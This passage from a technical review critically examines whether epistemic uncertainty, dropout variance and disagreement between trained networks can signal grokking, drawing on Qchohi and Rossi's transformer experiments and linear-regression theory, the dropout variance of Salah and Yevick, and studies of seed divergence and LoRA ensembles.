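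| Training tasks | Steps | *N* (approximate) | Initial standard deviation | Final standard deviation, flat weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100,000 | 21,500 | 0.0068 | 0.0112 |
| 64 | 100,000 | 43,100 | 0.0048 | 0.0079 |
| 128 | 100,000 | 86,100 | 0.0034 | 0.0056 |
| 256 | 100,000 | 172,000 | 0.0024 | 0.0040 |
| 512 | 200,000 | 344,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0046 |

The longer training at 512 tasks offsets part of the effect for flat weights, whose final standard deviation is about 2.4 times smaller than at 32 tasks but slightly larger than at 256. The longer training is also a confound, since the networks trained on 512 tasks had twice as many steps to generalise.

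Increasing the sample size from 128 to 256 tasks would by itself roughly halve the predictive variance. If epistemic uncertainty drops by far more than half, the networks' predictions have probably also become less sensitive to noise in the weights. This would not be conclusive, because disagreement does not always shrink in proportion to the variance. When a network strongly favours one answer, only unusually large noise changes that answer, so a modest cut in the noise can remove most of the disagreement.

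The confound from *N* affects the uncertainty but not the change in accuracy. He et al. found the same kind of change without using a posterior. Repeating the IVON grid with the same *N* everywhere would show how much of the drop in uncertainty is not due to *N*. Changes within a single run are also unaffected, because *N* stays fixed throughout.

### Uncertainty over a single run

Qchohi and Rossi plot accuracy and epistemic uncertainty for the full transformer during training, and report that uncertainty peaks before accuracy crosses its threshold.

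The caption to this plot does not name the method or the test split. The method is almost certainly IVON. Ordinary AdamW training gives a single set of weights, so there is no disagreement to measure, and the Laplace approximation was available only for the final networks. The split is harder to infer. A gap between the two curves is informative only if both come from the same split, because a network may handle new inputs on familiar tasks long before it handles new tasks.

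The paper describes the collapse in uncertainty as coming before the transition in some passages, but as simultaneous with it in the abstract and conclusion. The plotted curve shows only that uncertainty peaks, and so begins to fall, before accuracy reaches the threshold. The steep part of the fall could still coincide with the rise in accuracy, in which case both descriptions would be partly right.

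An uncertainty peak before the threshold may also come too late to warn of the transition's start. The threshold is 95% accuracy in the simplified linear model that accompanies the experiments, but the caption for the transformer gives no figure. If the transformer's threshold is also 95%, accuracy on new tasks could start to climb at step 20,000 and reach the threshold at step 40,000, with uncertainty peaking at step 30,000. The peak would come 10,000 steps before the threshold but 10,000 steps after accuracy began to improve, so someone with a labelled test set would have noticed the transition first.

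The usable lead time is shorter still, because an observer can identify the peak only after uncertainty has fallen by more than its normal fluctuation. With only 16 samples, the cap of 2.77 nats could also flatten a high peak and make its timing less certain.

Uncertainty is lower both before and after its peak, so a single low reading does not show whether a network has generalised or has not yet reached the stage at which its samples disagree. A researcher would need the history of the run or a second measure to distinguish the two.

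Despite these limits, the curve is the most relevant result in the paper. It shows uncertainty rising and falling in one network whose sample size never changes. IVON's standard deviations change slowly, and for flat weights they even grow by about 65% in 100,000 steps, so a sharp fall in uncertainty suggests that the mean weights moved to a region less sensitive to noise. This would be expected if the network had replaced many memorised answers with a more robust mechanism, but the curve alone is not enough to identify the mechanism.

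### Whether the signal needs labels

Qchohi and Rossi describe epistemic uncertainty as a practical label-free diagnostic. The calculation does not use the correct answer to the question being tested, but in this experiment, measuring uncertainty on the last answer for a new task requires a prompt containing 31 triplets from that task with their correct values of *z*.

Those values are enough to measure accuracy directly. The network predicts every *z* before it receives the correct one, so we can compare its 31st prediction with the 31st value in the prompt without extra labels. Anyone who can build the prompt can therefore track accuracy on the new task without Bayesian methods. The signal would be more useful where the inputs come without solved examples, as in the single-table arithmetic of Power and colleagues, or where the prompt describes a task in words.

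### Changing the prompt of a trained network

In two further experiments, Qchohi and Rossi kept trained networks fixed and changed only the prompt. Both experiments used networks trained on 256 tasks and 80% of the input pairs.

The first experiment varied the context length from 1 triplet to 32. As the context grew, epistemic uncertainty rose and then fell. A likely explanation is that with almost no examples, every weight sample gives a nearly uniform prediction, so the samples agree and the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. With a few more examples, each sample gives a higher probability to a particular answer, but the answer differs between samples. With many examples, the samples all favour the same answer.

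The initial rise depends on the definition of "epistemic". In everyday terms, an observer who has one triplet lacks knowledge of *a* and *b* that more examples would supply. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) use the word in that sense in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, where uncertainty from too few examples in the prompt is epistemic and only uncertainty inherent in the prediction task is aleatoric. Under their definition, a one-triplet prompt would have high epistemic uncertainty, which an ideal solver would lose once it had enough triplets. Qchohi and Rossi's definition counts only disagreement between weight samples. Researchers comparing results across papers on in-context learning have to check which of the two definitions each paper uses.

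When discussing context length, Qchohi and Rossi cite Rosso and colleagues, who studied how epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. However, more training data changes the posterior over the weights, whereas a longer prompt changes only the input. Qchohi and Rossi also cite experiments with language models that are closer parallels. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that adding examples to a prompt can first make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy and then a better one, and Wang and colleagues (2025) found that adding examples can reduce both total and epistemic uncertainty.

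The second experiment replaced answers in the prompt with wrong ones, at rates from 0 to 100%, and left the final question and its correct answer unchanged. Both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose as the rate of wrong answers increased.

At moderate noise levels, this rise in uncertainty cannot come from a lack of information. If half of 31 context answers are wrong, the true coefficients still fit about 15 of them. Any other pair of coefficients agrees with a given answer about one time in 29, so it fits about one of the 31 by chance. A solver that looked for the best-fitting pair would almost always find the right one. But the networks trained on prompts without errors, so their training did not reward methods that tolerate errors. The rise therefore reflects how the networks reach their answers more than how much information the prompts contain.

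Together, the two experiments show that epistemic uncertainty can change substantially while the weights and their posterior stay fixed. Using it to monitor training therefore requires the same test prompts throughout a run. If the prompts change between checkpoints, for example because later ones are longer or cleaner, uncertainty may fall with no change in the network's abilities. The experiments also show that splitting uncertainty into two parts does not isolate the effect of noisy answers, since corrupting the context raises both parts.

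### Caveats and follow-up work

Qchohi and Rossi acknowledge that their findings come from one synthetic setting and a simplified theoretical model. They leave larger models and other language tasks to future work, and advise caution in interpreting changes in uncertainty in more complex settings. The experiments varied the number of tasks, the share of inputs and the seed, but used only one architecture and one modulus, so they cannot show whether the timing of the peak depends on network size.

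Running the experiments again would take considerable compute. The project used about 12,000 hours on data-centre accelerators, roughly half for development and half for the final runs. Testing the timing alone would take less, because it needs only a few IVON runs that generalise and a few that do not, with uncertainty and accuracy recorded frequently on the same split.

The follow-up so far comes from the same group. Qchohi and Rossi (2026) presented a related poster, *A Bayesian perspective on learning to grok in-context examples*, in July 2026 at a symposium held alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. Qchohi's master's thesis, *On the Role of Uncertainty in In-Context Grokking* (2026), which Rossi co-supervised, adds Monte Carlo dropout to IVON and Laplace, and its abstract describes measurements with these methods throughout training. Any Laplace or dropout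 curves over time in the thesis would provide a check on IVON's peak that the paper lacks, but the Politecnico di Torino has restricted the full text to its staff until 27 March 2027. No independent replication or published reply was known by October 2026.

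## Why uncertainty peaks in a solvable linear model

In Qchohi and Rossi's transformer, epistemic uncertainty peaks before accuracy reaches its threshold. To explain this, they study linear regression, because they consider a rigorous analysis of the transformer out of reach. In linear regression, short formulas give the error and the uncertainty at every moment of training. Their model produces a delayed peak, but in a different kind of uncertainty from the one they measured in the transformer. The kind they measured behaves quite differently in the model.

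### Delayed generalisation in linear regression

The underlying model comes from *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023). A fixed "teacher" computes a weighted sum of input features, and a "student" of the same form learns the teacher's weights from examples by gradient descent. The features are independent Gaussian random numbers, and in the simplest version the labels contain no noise. The student has no hidden layers and no internal mechanism to discover. For a given input, its error depends only on the gap between its weights and the teacher's.

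Generalisation can still come late, because training inputs vary more in some directions (combinations of features) than in others. Suppose their variance is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, while new inputs have a variance of 1 in both. If the student's weights start out wrong by 1 in each direction, the squared error is 1.01 on the training data and 2 on new data. Gradient descent corrects the weights in each direction at a rate proportional to the variance of the training inputs in that direction, so it corrects them 100 times faster in the first direction than in the second. Once the weights are right in the first direction, training error has fallen to 0.01, about 1% of its starting value, but test error is still 1 because new inputs vary as much in the second direction as in the first.

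Such directions arise by chance even when all the features have the same variance in the population. With 1,000 features and 1,235 examples, some combinations of features vary very little across the sample. When both numbers are large, the variances of the training data along its principal directions follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. If *s* is the square root of the ratio of features to examples, these variances lie between (1 − *s*)² and (1 + *s*)². They range from 0.25 to 2.25 at a ratio of 0.25, and from 0.01 to 3.61 at a ratio of 0.81.

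Levi and colleagues assume that the student's initial error is spread evenly over these directions. Both losses then become averages over the Marchenko–Pastur distribution:

$$\text{training loss} \approx \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\nu\, e^{-4\eta\nu t}\big], \qquad \text{test loss} \approx \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[e^{-4\eta\nu t}\big]$$

where ν is the variance of the training data in a direction and η is the learning rate. The only difference between the two is the extra factor of ν in the training loss. In simulations with 1,000 features, the measured losses matched the predictions closely without any fitted parameters. At a ratio of 0.1 the training and test curves were indistinguishable, and at 0.9 they were far apart. When features outnumber examples, some directions do not vary in the training data at all and the student never learns them. At a ratio of 1.5, a third of the initial test loss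 remains for ever.

Levi and colleagues define accuracy for regression by counting a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance ε. Accuracy is then a fixed function of the loss, and it rises sharply when the loss falls past the tolerance, even though nothing in the training changes at that moment. They conclude that grokking in this model is an artefact of how accuracy is defined and involves no switch from memorising to understanding. With enough outputs, for example, both training and test accuracy are close to 100% almost from the start, and the delay disappears. Nanda and colleagues' transformer differs because it developed a new mechanism for addition before its test accuracy jumped.

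Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) point out in *To Grok Grokking* that Levi and colleagues' derivation is not fully rigorous and covers only Gaussian data with roughly as many features as examples. They prove that delayed generalisation occurs in linear regression with weight decay under more general conditions, including when features far outnumber examples. There, a small enough weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long. Gning and Dohmatob find a related effect in their classification model. When the number of noise features approaches the number of examples, the slowest directions become nearly flat and test accuracy takes much longer to rise. The link between slow directions and delayed generalisation therefore does not depend on the details of Levi and colleagues' model.

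### A posterior that moves during training

Qchohi and Rossi turn the student into a Bayesian model. The labels have Gaussian noise of variance *v*, and each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ². The approximate posterior is a Gaussian with a mean *m* and a full covariance matrix Σ, so it can represent correlations between weights. During training it follows

$$\dot m = b - A m, \qquad \dot\Sigma = 2I - A\Sigma - \Sigma A$$

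$$A = \frac{X^{\top}X}{v} + \frac{I}{\tau^2}, \qquad b = \frac{X^{\top}y}{v}$$

The dots denote rates of change, *X* holds the training inputs, *y* holds their labels and *I* is the identity matrix. The matrix *A* is the curvature of the total loss, including the prior.

The equations come from *Variational inference via Wasserstein gradient flows* (2022), where they describe the path of steepest descent in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a Gaussian and its target. Distance along this path measures how far probability mass has to move. *Bridging the Gap Between Variational Inference and Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2023) shows that a common form of Gaussian variational inference takes small discrete steps along the same path, so the equations resemble a procedure researchers use.

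Each principal direction of the training data evolves independently. If the data has variance ν in a direction and there are *n* examples, the curvature there is *a* = *n*ν/*v* + 1/τ², and the solutions are

$$m(t) = m_\infty + e^{-at}(m_0 - m_\infty), \qquad \sigma^2(t) = \frac{1}{a} + e^{-2at}\Big(\sigma_0^2 - \frac{1}{a}\Big)$$

The subscripts 0 and ∞ mark the start and end of training. The mean approaches its final value exponentially, and the variance does so at twice the rate. The final variance, 1/*a*, is the inverse of the curvature, as in IVON and the Laplace approximation. In this model, training ends at the exact posterior, because that posterior is Gaussian and the approximation can represent every Gaussian.

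### The delay formula

Qchohi and Rossi track the excess risk, which is half the expected squared error minus the value it settles at. Late in training, only the directions with the lowest variance still contribute. For these, ν is close to (1 − *s*)², so the extra factor of ν in the training risk becomes constant. Both risks then decay in proportion to *t*<sup>−3/2</sup>e<sup>−2*at*</sup>, where *a* is now the curvature in the slowest direction. The test risk is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*)².

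The delay is the time the test risk needs to make up that factor. At an exponential rate of 2*a* this takes log(1/(1 − *s*)²)/2*a*, or

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\log\dfrac{1}{1-s}}{\dfrac{n}{v}(1-s)^2 + \dfrac{1}{\tau^2}}$$

Without the prior term, this is Levi and colleagues' result with *n*/*v* in place of 2η. The table gives its values for *n*/*v* = 100 and 1/τ² = 0.1.

| Ratio of features to examples | Lowest variance in the training data | Late test risk ÷ training risk | Curvature in the slowest direction | Delay |
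|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 25.1 | 0.028 |
| 0.81 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.1 | 2.09 |

The delay is about 76 times longer at the higher ratio. Most of the increase comes from the slowest direction, which relaxes 23 times more slowly, and the rest comes from the larger gap between the two risks. The prior limits the delay because it pulls on every direction equally, including those the data barely constrain. At a ratio of 0.99, the prior term reduces the delay from about 2,100 to about 52.

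The formula also leaves out a correction that shortens the delay. The *t*<sup>−3/2</sup> factor is smaller at the later of the two times, so the test risk reaches the same level sooner than the exponential alone implies. This correction fades only slowly as the tolerance shrinks. With a ratio of 0.81 and a tolerance of a thousandth of the initial excess risk, calculating the averages in full gives a delay of about 1.1 between training and test accuracy reaching 95%, roughly half of what the formula predicts. The delay still grows steeply with the ratio.

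### An uncertainty that peaks at 50% accuracy

To obtain a peak, Qchohi and Rossi again count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below ε. They then ask how uncertain the outcome is when the weights are drawn at random from the approximate posterior. If the prediction is correct with probability *P*, the uncertainty is the binary entropy

$$h(P) = -P\log P - (1-P)\log(1-P)$$

This entropy is highest at *P* = 0.5. All of it counts as epistemic, because the weights determine whether the prediction is correct.

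The analysis models the prediction error as a Gaussian with mean zero and variance equal to twice the excess risk. A prediction counts as correct if its error is within a tolerance of √ε. When the excess risk is about 1.10ε, half the predictions are correct and the entropy peaks. Accuracy reaches 95% when the tolerance is about two standard deviations of the error, which happens once the excess risk has fallen to about ε/8. The excess risk passes 1.10ε before it reaches ε/8, so the entropy peaks before accuracy reaches 95%.

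In the approximation, *P* is the accuracy, so the uncertainty is the binary entropy of accuracy and peaks when accuracy passes 50%. The peak therefore comes before 95% accuracy for any accuracy curve that rises steadily from below 50% to above 95%, whatever the model or the cause of the rise. The paper does not state this result, but it follows directly from the formulas.

The next table gives the times of these events at a ratio of 0.81. The prior and *n*/*v* are the same as before, and the tolerance is a thousandth of the initial excess risk. The times are calculated from the full averages, but the error is treated as in the paper.

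| Event | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty peaks and accuracy passes 50% | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy reaches 95% | 0.48 | 1.59 |

On new data, uncertainty peaks about 0.7 time units before accuracy reaches 95%. This gap is only the time accuracy takes to climb from 50% to 95%, although it would look like a useful lead time on a plot.

The measure also requires labels, because deciding whether a prediction falls within the tolerance requires the correct answer. It therefore cannot provide the label-free diagnostic that Qchohi and Rossi propose for transformers. Anyone who has the labels can plot accuracy directly, which is more informative than the entropy because the entropy is 0.50 nats at both 20% and 80% accuracy.

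Treating this quantity as disagreement between weight samples is also a problem because the excess risk combines two sources of error, the spread of the posterior and the distance of its mean from the true weights. If the posterior is extremely narrow, all samples make almost the same prediction, so on most inputs they are all correct or all wrong, and the true entropy is close to zero. But if half the inputs fall in each group, accuracy is 50% and the approximate formula gives the maximum entropy. The paper's exact expression avoids this problem by calculating the success probability for each input separately. The approximation is reasonable only when most of the remaining error comes from the spread of the posterior.

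### The label-free uncertainty of the same model

The appendix to the paper also works out the ordinary epistemic uncertainty, which compares predictions with one another and needs no labels. For an input *x* it is

$$\text{epistemic}(x,t) = \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{x^{\top}\Sigma_t\,x}{v}\right)$$

where *x*<sup>⊤</sup>Σ<sub>*t*</sub>*x* is the predictive variance. This is the linear counterpart of the quantity that Qchohi and Rossi measured in their transformer. They show that its average over new inputs is approximately monotone if the initial covariance lies wholly below or wholly above the final one. If the posterior starts too narrow in every direction, uncertainty only rises, and if it starts too wide, uncertainty only falls.

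With the numbers used above and a ratio of 0.81, the average epistemic uncertainty of a posterior that starts with no spread rises throughout training to about 0.82 nats, even as the test error falls. If the posterior starts as wide as the prior, its uncertainty falls from about 3.35 nats to the same value. If the mean starts at the same point in both cases, it follows the same path, so the two models' mean predictions generalise at the same time. Whether uncertainty rises or falls depends only on the initial spread, which the experimenter chooses.

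The remaining possibility is an initial spread that is too wide in some directions and too narrow in others. If the variance starts equal in every direction, the solution for σ² above implies that predictive variance on a given input can fall and then rise, but cannot rise and then fall. High-curvature directions have the smallest final variances, so they start too wide and shrink quickly, while flatter directions start too narrow and widen slowly. This produces a dip, the opposite of the transformer's peak. A peak would require an initial posterior that is already narrow where the data are informative and too wide where they are not. IVON does not start that way in Qchohi and Rossi's experiments, because it gives every weight the same initial variance.

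The equation for Σ depends on the training inputs, the assumed noise, the prior and the initial spread, but not on the labels *y* or the mean. Replacing every training label with a random number would therefore leave the curve of epistemic uncertainty unchanged, even though the model would learn nothing useful. In this model, label-free uncertainty cannot distinguish a run that generalises from one that does not.

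The transformer's uncertainty most likely fell because its mean weights reached a region where noise disturbs the predictions less. Linear regression has no such regions, because the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights is always the input. The linearity that makes the model solvable therefore excludes this likely cause of the drop in uncertainty that the model was meant to explain.

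### Assumptions behind the formulas

The derivation assumes that the final mean equals the true weights and that the training residuals end at zero. Neither can hold exactly, because the prior pulls the final mean towards zero. With noise-free labels and the numbers above, the final mean falls about 9% short of the true weight in the slowest direction at a ratio of 0.81. Levi and colleagues found that weight decay has a similar effect. It leaves a small permanent loss, which is larger on new data than on the training data, so accuracy never becomes perfect if the tolerance is too strict. With noisy labels, test error can also dip below its final value before rising again, which makes the excess risk negative for part of training.

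The spread that remains when training ends is a more serious difficulty. The excess risk excludes this spread, but weights drawn from the final posterior still disagree and make errors. The approximation therefore requires a tolerance much larger than the final spread, while the late-time formulas require one much smaller than the initial error. Both conditions can hold if the data are informative enough, but they conflict for the numbers used here. Suppose the true weights come from the prior and the posterior starts at zero with almost no spread. With the tolerance in the table, the final spread alone would limit accuracy on new data to about 25%. Accuracy would never reach 50%, and the thresholded uncertainty would rise without peaking.

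The delay also depends on the assumption that the initial error is spread evenly over all directions. If the student started with almost no error in the slow directions, little would be left to learn late in training, and the delay would largely disappear.

### How much of the delay survives

The theory does explain why a measure can keep changing on new data long after it has settled on the training data. Qchohi and Rossi argue that accuracy and uncertainty share a delay because both depend on the same slow directions. Their argument is sound for accuracy, as far as the approximations hold. It also partly holds for label-free uncertainty, because predictive variance gives much more weight to the slow directions on new inputs than on training inputs. If the posterior starts with no spread and the ratio is 0.81, predictive variance completes 95% of its rise by about 0.12 time units on training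 inputs and by about 0.53 on new ones.

The delay occurs only if the posterior represents correlations between weights, which a factorised Gaussian like IVON's cannot do. In the linear model all features have nearly the same variance, so a factorised Gaussian treats every weight as equally well determined. Its variances on both training and new inputs would complete 95% of their change by about 0.015 time units, and its final predictive variance on new inputs would be about a fifth of the correct value. The slow directions would still delay the mean, and therefore test accuracy, so the variance would settle long before accuracy began to rise.

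## Variance under dropout and disagreement between trained networks

Qchohi and Rossi drew their weight samples from IVON and the Laplace approximation. Other researchers have measured spread without fitting a posterior, either by switching off random parts of one network or by training several networks and comparing their predictions. The experiment closest to grokking uses dropout, but its measure requires labels and may mostly repeat the test accuracy curve.

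### Variance of test accuracy under dropout

Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, trained a small network to add numbers modulo 53. It had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and trained on half of the 2,809 possible pairs, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. At checkpoints during training, they froze the weights and ran the test pairs through the network 100 times with a dropout rate of 0.3. Each pass gave a slightly different test accuracy, and they calculated the variance of those 100 accuracies.

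The variance was close to zero while the network fitted the training pairs but failed on the test pairs. It rose quickly as generalisation began, peaked, and returned to nearly zero once test accuracy reached its maximum.

They also plotted test accuracy against dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 at several epochs (passes through the training data). At epoch 500, accuracy was close to zero at every rate. By epoch 1,000 it had started to rise, but even a little dropout reduced it. At epoch 1,500 the network had generalised, and dropout had little effect below a rate of 0.2 and no substantial effect until about 0.5.

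Dropout noise is proportional to the size of the weights, so at a fixed dropout rate its relative size stays constant during training. The improvement between epochs 1,000 and 1,500 therefore suggests that the network became less sensitive to noise. This fits the most likely explanation for the fall in uncertainty in Qchohi and Rossi's transformer, where the spread of the weights changed only slowly. The curve at epoch 500 cannot be used to judge sensitivity, because the network had no test accuracy for dropout to reduce.

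Salah and Yevick do not mention dropout when describing their training procedure. If they used it only at test time, their measure reflects how well the network tolerates dropout rather than the spread of an approximate posterior.

### How much of the peak follows from accuracy

The variance requires labels, so it is useful only if it adds information beyond the test accuracy curve. Simple limits show that it might add little.

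Let *p* be the mean accuracy over the random passes. A quantity that always lies between 0 and 1 and has mean *p* cannot have a variance above *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance must be small whenever accuracy is near 0 or 1. How close it comes to this limit depends on whether the test answers change together. If each of *n* test pairs has the same chance *p* of a correct answer, and ρ is the average correlation between two pairs, then

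$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\right]$$

Salah and Yevick had about 1,400 test pairs, which gives the following values.

| Mean accuracy | Variance if answers flip independently | Variance if all answers flip together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000007 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.000064 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.00018 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.000064 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.000007 | 0.0099 |

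Both columns rise and then fall as accuracy goes from 0% to 100%, peaking at 50%. The variance should therefore peak during grokking even if it contains no information beyond the accuracy. The uncertainty in Qchohi and Rossi's linear model peaks at 50% accuracy for much the same reason.

Variance above the independent value would be new information, showing that switching off certain units changes many answers at once. This might happen if those answers depended on a shared mechanism. An average correlation of only 1% would raise the variance at 50% accuracy from 0.00018 to 0.0027. With 100 passes, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 14%, so an increase of that size would be easy to detect.

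A rise in variance before accuracy changes would also be informative, but the upper limit on variance means any such rise must be small. At 1% accuracy, the variance can't exceed 0.0099, even if all the answers switch between right and wrong together.

The variance also depends on how the software applies dropout. Standard code draws a new random pattern for each example in a batch, so the answers flip independently of one another. If Salah and Yevick's passes worked this way, the variance could not exceed 0.00018, and it would be lower if the network was always right on some pairs and always wrong on others. Detecting answers that fail together requires using the same dropout pattern for every example in a pass. Salah and Yevick do not say which method they used.

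The paper's conclusion calls the rise in variance a precursor of grokking, but its results section places the rise at the onset of generalisation and gives no lead time. The variance could even lag behind ordinary test accuracy, which is measured with all units switched on. At epoch 1,000, dropout reduces accuracy, so the mean accuracy over the random passes is lower than ordinary test accuracy and passes 50% later. If the variance simply follows that mean, it peaks after ordinary test accuracy has passed 50%.

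Salah and Yevick also report no repeated seeds for this measure. Some of their networks never generalised, for example when they froze the embeddings (the learned vectors that represent the input numbers), but they do not give the dropout variance for those runs. Such runs can reveal whether a supposed signal of generalisation also appears in networks that never generalise. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) describes a choice of training examples that reliably prevents delayed generalisation, even though the architecture, optimiser, dataset size and type of task stay the same. Its counterexamples show that several commonly used indicators are not enough on their own to predict grokking.

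### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

The disagreement between two trained networks is the share of inputs on which their top answers differ, so measuring it requires no labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that this share is often close to the networks' test error. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets. Jiang and colleagues found that it also approximately held for networks trained on the same data with different random seeds, which is more surprising because such networks might be expected to make the same mistakes.

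In one experiment, they trained classifiers on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. The averages below come from 100 networks for each source of randomness.

| What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

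Jiang and colleagues proved that the two figures are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. Calibration here means that when a given share of the networks chooses an answer, that answer is correct equally often. The proof is short for a yes/no question:

1. Take all the inputs on which a share *q* of the networks answers "yes".
2. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an input if one answers "yes" and the other "no", which has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*).
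3. If the ensemble is calibrated, "yes" is correct on a share *q* of these inputs. A random network gets those wrong with probability 1 − *q*, and gets the others wrong with probability *q*.
4. The expected error is therefore *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*, which is also 2*q*(1 − *q*).

The same argument applies at every value of *q*, and so to the whole dataset. With *q* = 0.8, for example, the error and disagreement rates are both 32%. But if "yes" is correct on only half of those inputs, the error rises to 50% while disagreement remains at 32%.

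Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the result follows mostly from assuming calibration. They show that disagreement is the error rate an ensemble would have if its own predictions generated the labels. If the ensemble is calibrated, the real labels match those predictions closely enough for disagreement to equal test error. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, which could be used to measure test error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the final version of their paper, but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

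Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption on an ensemble of 25 image classifiers. Calibration worsened as the networks disagreed more, both on ordinary test images and on images from a partly different source. The assumption is therefore least reliable where disagreement is high, as it may be before grokking. However, test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, a closer relationship than the calibration measurements would suggest.

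They also point out that disagreement reflects total uncertainty, not just the epistemic part. Suppose one network gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49. Their top answers differ, but their epistemic uncertainty is only 0.0002 nats because the predictions are almost the same.

### Disagreement during a transition

Jiang and colleagues compared networks that had finished training and fitted their training data almost perfectly. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have tracked disagreement between separately trained networks through grokking. Researchers have proposed many other diagnostics, and *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of such measures, cites some based on the geometry of the loss, the spectra of the weights and the synchronisation of internal circuits.

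If disagreement equalled test error throughout grokking, it could be used to estimate the test curve without labels, but it would not signal the transition in advance. Two networks agree on an answer only if both are right or both make the same mistake. Disagreement between their top answers can therefore fall before accuracy rises only if they begin to give the same wrong answers.

Disagreement could even fall late if the networks generalise at different times. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 weights on addition modulo 10. Across ten seeds, test accuracy began to rise sharply between about epoch 320 and epoch 760. Disagreement between the first and last of these networks to generalise would have stayed high until the last one did.

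A simple calculation shows the size of the effect for a task with 97 possible answers, assuming that each network either answers every test question correctly or guesses at random.

| Share of networks that have generalised | Average test error | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 25% | 74% | 93% |
| 50% | 49% | 74% |
| 75% | 25% | 43% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The two rates match at the start and the end but separate in between, because the ensemble is no longer calibrated. When half the networks have generalised, the answer with about half the votes is correct on every question, whereas in a calibrated ensemble it would be correct only about half the time. Real networks may generalise more gradually, but any spread in timing shifts disagreement in the same direction.

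Measures that compare full probabilities have more scope to move early, because two networks' predictions can become more alike before either one's top answer changes. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked a measure of this kind through the training of language models. They used the Pythia models, with between 14 million and 410 million weights, and compared five seeds of each size. Their measure was the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions of the next token, which needs no labels. It went through four phases:

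| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models were learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost unchanged | Predictions stay close to uniform |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Overall word frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | First use of context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, mainly in larger models | Better use of context |

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models became more accurate while growing less alike. Their later turn towards agreement coincided with the formation of induction heads, components that help a transformer continue patterns from earlier in a text. Barez and colleagues cite this ability as leaving only a small bump in the overall loss. Disagreement therefore changed direction at about the time of a transition that the loss curve barely shows, the closest existing case to the signal that researchers want for grokking.

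The saved models near the turn came from steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, which are too far apart to establish a warning, because the two events could have happened in a different order from the one the plotted points suggest. Fehlauer and colleagues caution that the gradual increase of the learning rate early in training may also have affected the pattern. A model can also improve without a fall in disagreement. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they began, and models of various sizes ended further apart on rare words, even though their loss had fallen.

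### Uncertainty while a language model is fine-tuned

Training several large language models from scratch takes too much computation for most researchers, but training an ensemble of small add-ons to one model is feasible. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps a trained model's weights fixed and adds a pair of thin matrices to some of its layers. Fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) changes only those matrices. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2025) built such an ensemble from Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. Each member had about 3.4 million additional weights, trained on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions.

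They fine-tuned for ten epochs and measured total and epistemic uncertainty with ensembles of five models. Loss on held-out questions was lowest at epoch 3 and then rose, which normally indicates overfitting, but accuracy hardly fell. Separating correct from incorrect answers helped to explain this. By epoch 6, the ensemble gave most of its correct answers with almost no uncertainty. The individual models had also become more confident in their wrong answers, which raised the loss, but they disagreed about nearly all of them, so epistemic uncertainty was high for those answers.

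Balabanov and Linander infer that the ensemble kept improving on most questions after its loss reached its minimum. They also suggest that high epistemic uncertainty could be used to filter out wrong answers. The result shows that the loss can get worse while the uncertainty on most questions still improves. But the researchers needed labels to separate the two groups of questions, and a single average over all questions would mix the falling uncertainty in one group with the high uncertainty in the other.

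The ensemble also answered questions from two parts of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, without being trained on them. On science and technology questions, many of its wrong answers had high total uncertainty but low epistemic uncertainty, because the models made similar predictions that spread probability over several answers. Much of this group was still there at epoch 10, well into overfitting. On social science questions, the models were more likely to move from shared uncertainty to disagreement. Low epistemic uncertainty on an unfamiliar subject therefore did not mean that the ensemble's answer was correct.

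Balabanov and Linander set one matrix in each pair to zero, so every ensemble member initially makes the same predictions as the original model. Epistemic uncertainty therefore starts at zero, however little the model has learned, and some of its early rise comes just from the members moving apart. The fine-tuned models showed no abrupt transition, so the experiment does not test whether uncertainty would predict one.

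### Variation between seeds near abrupt gains

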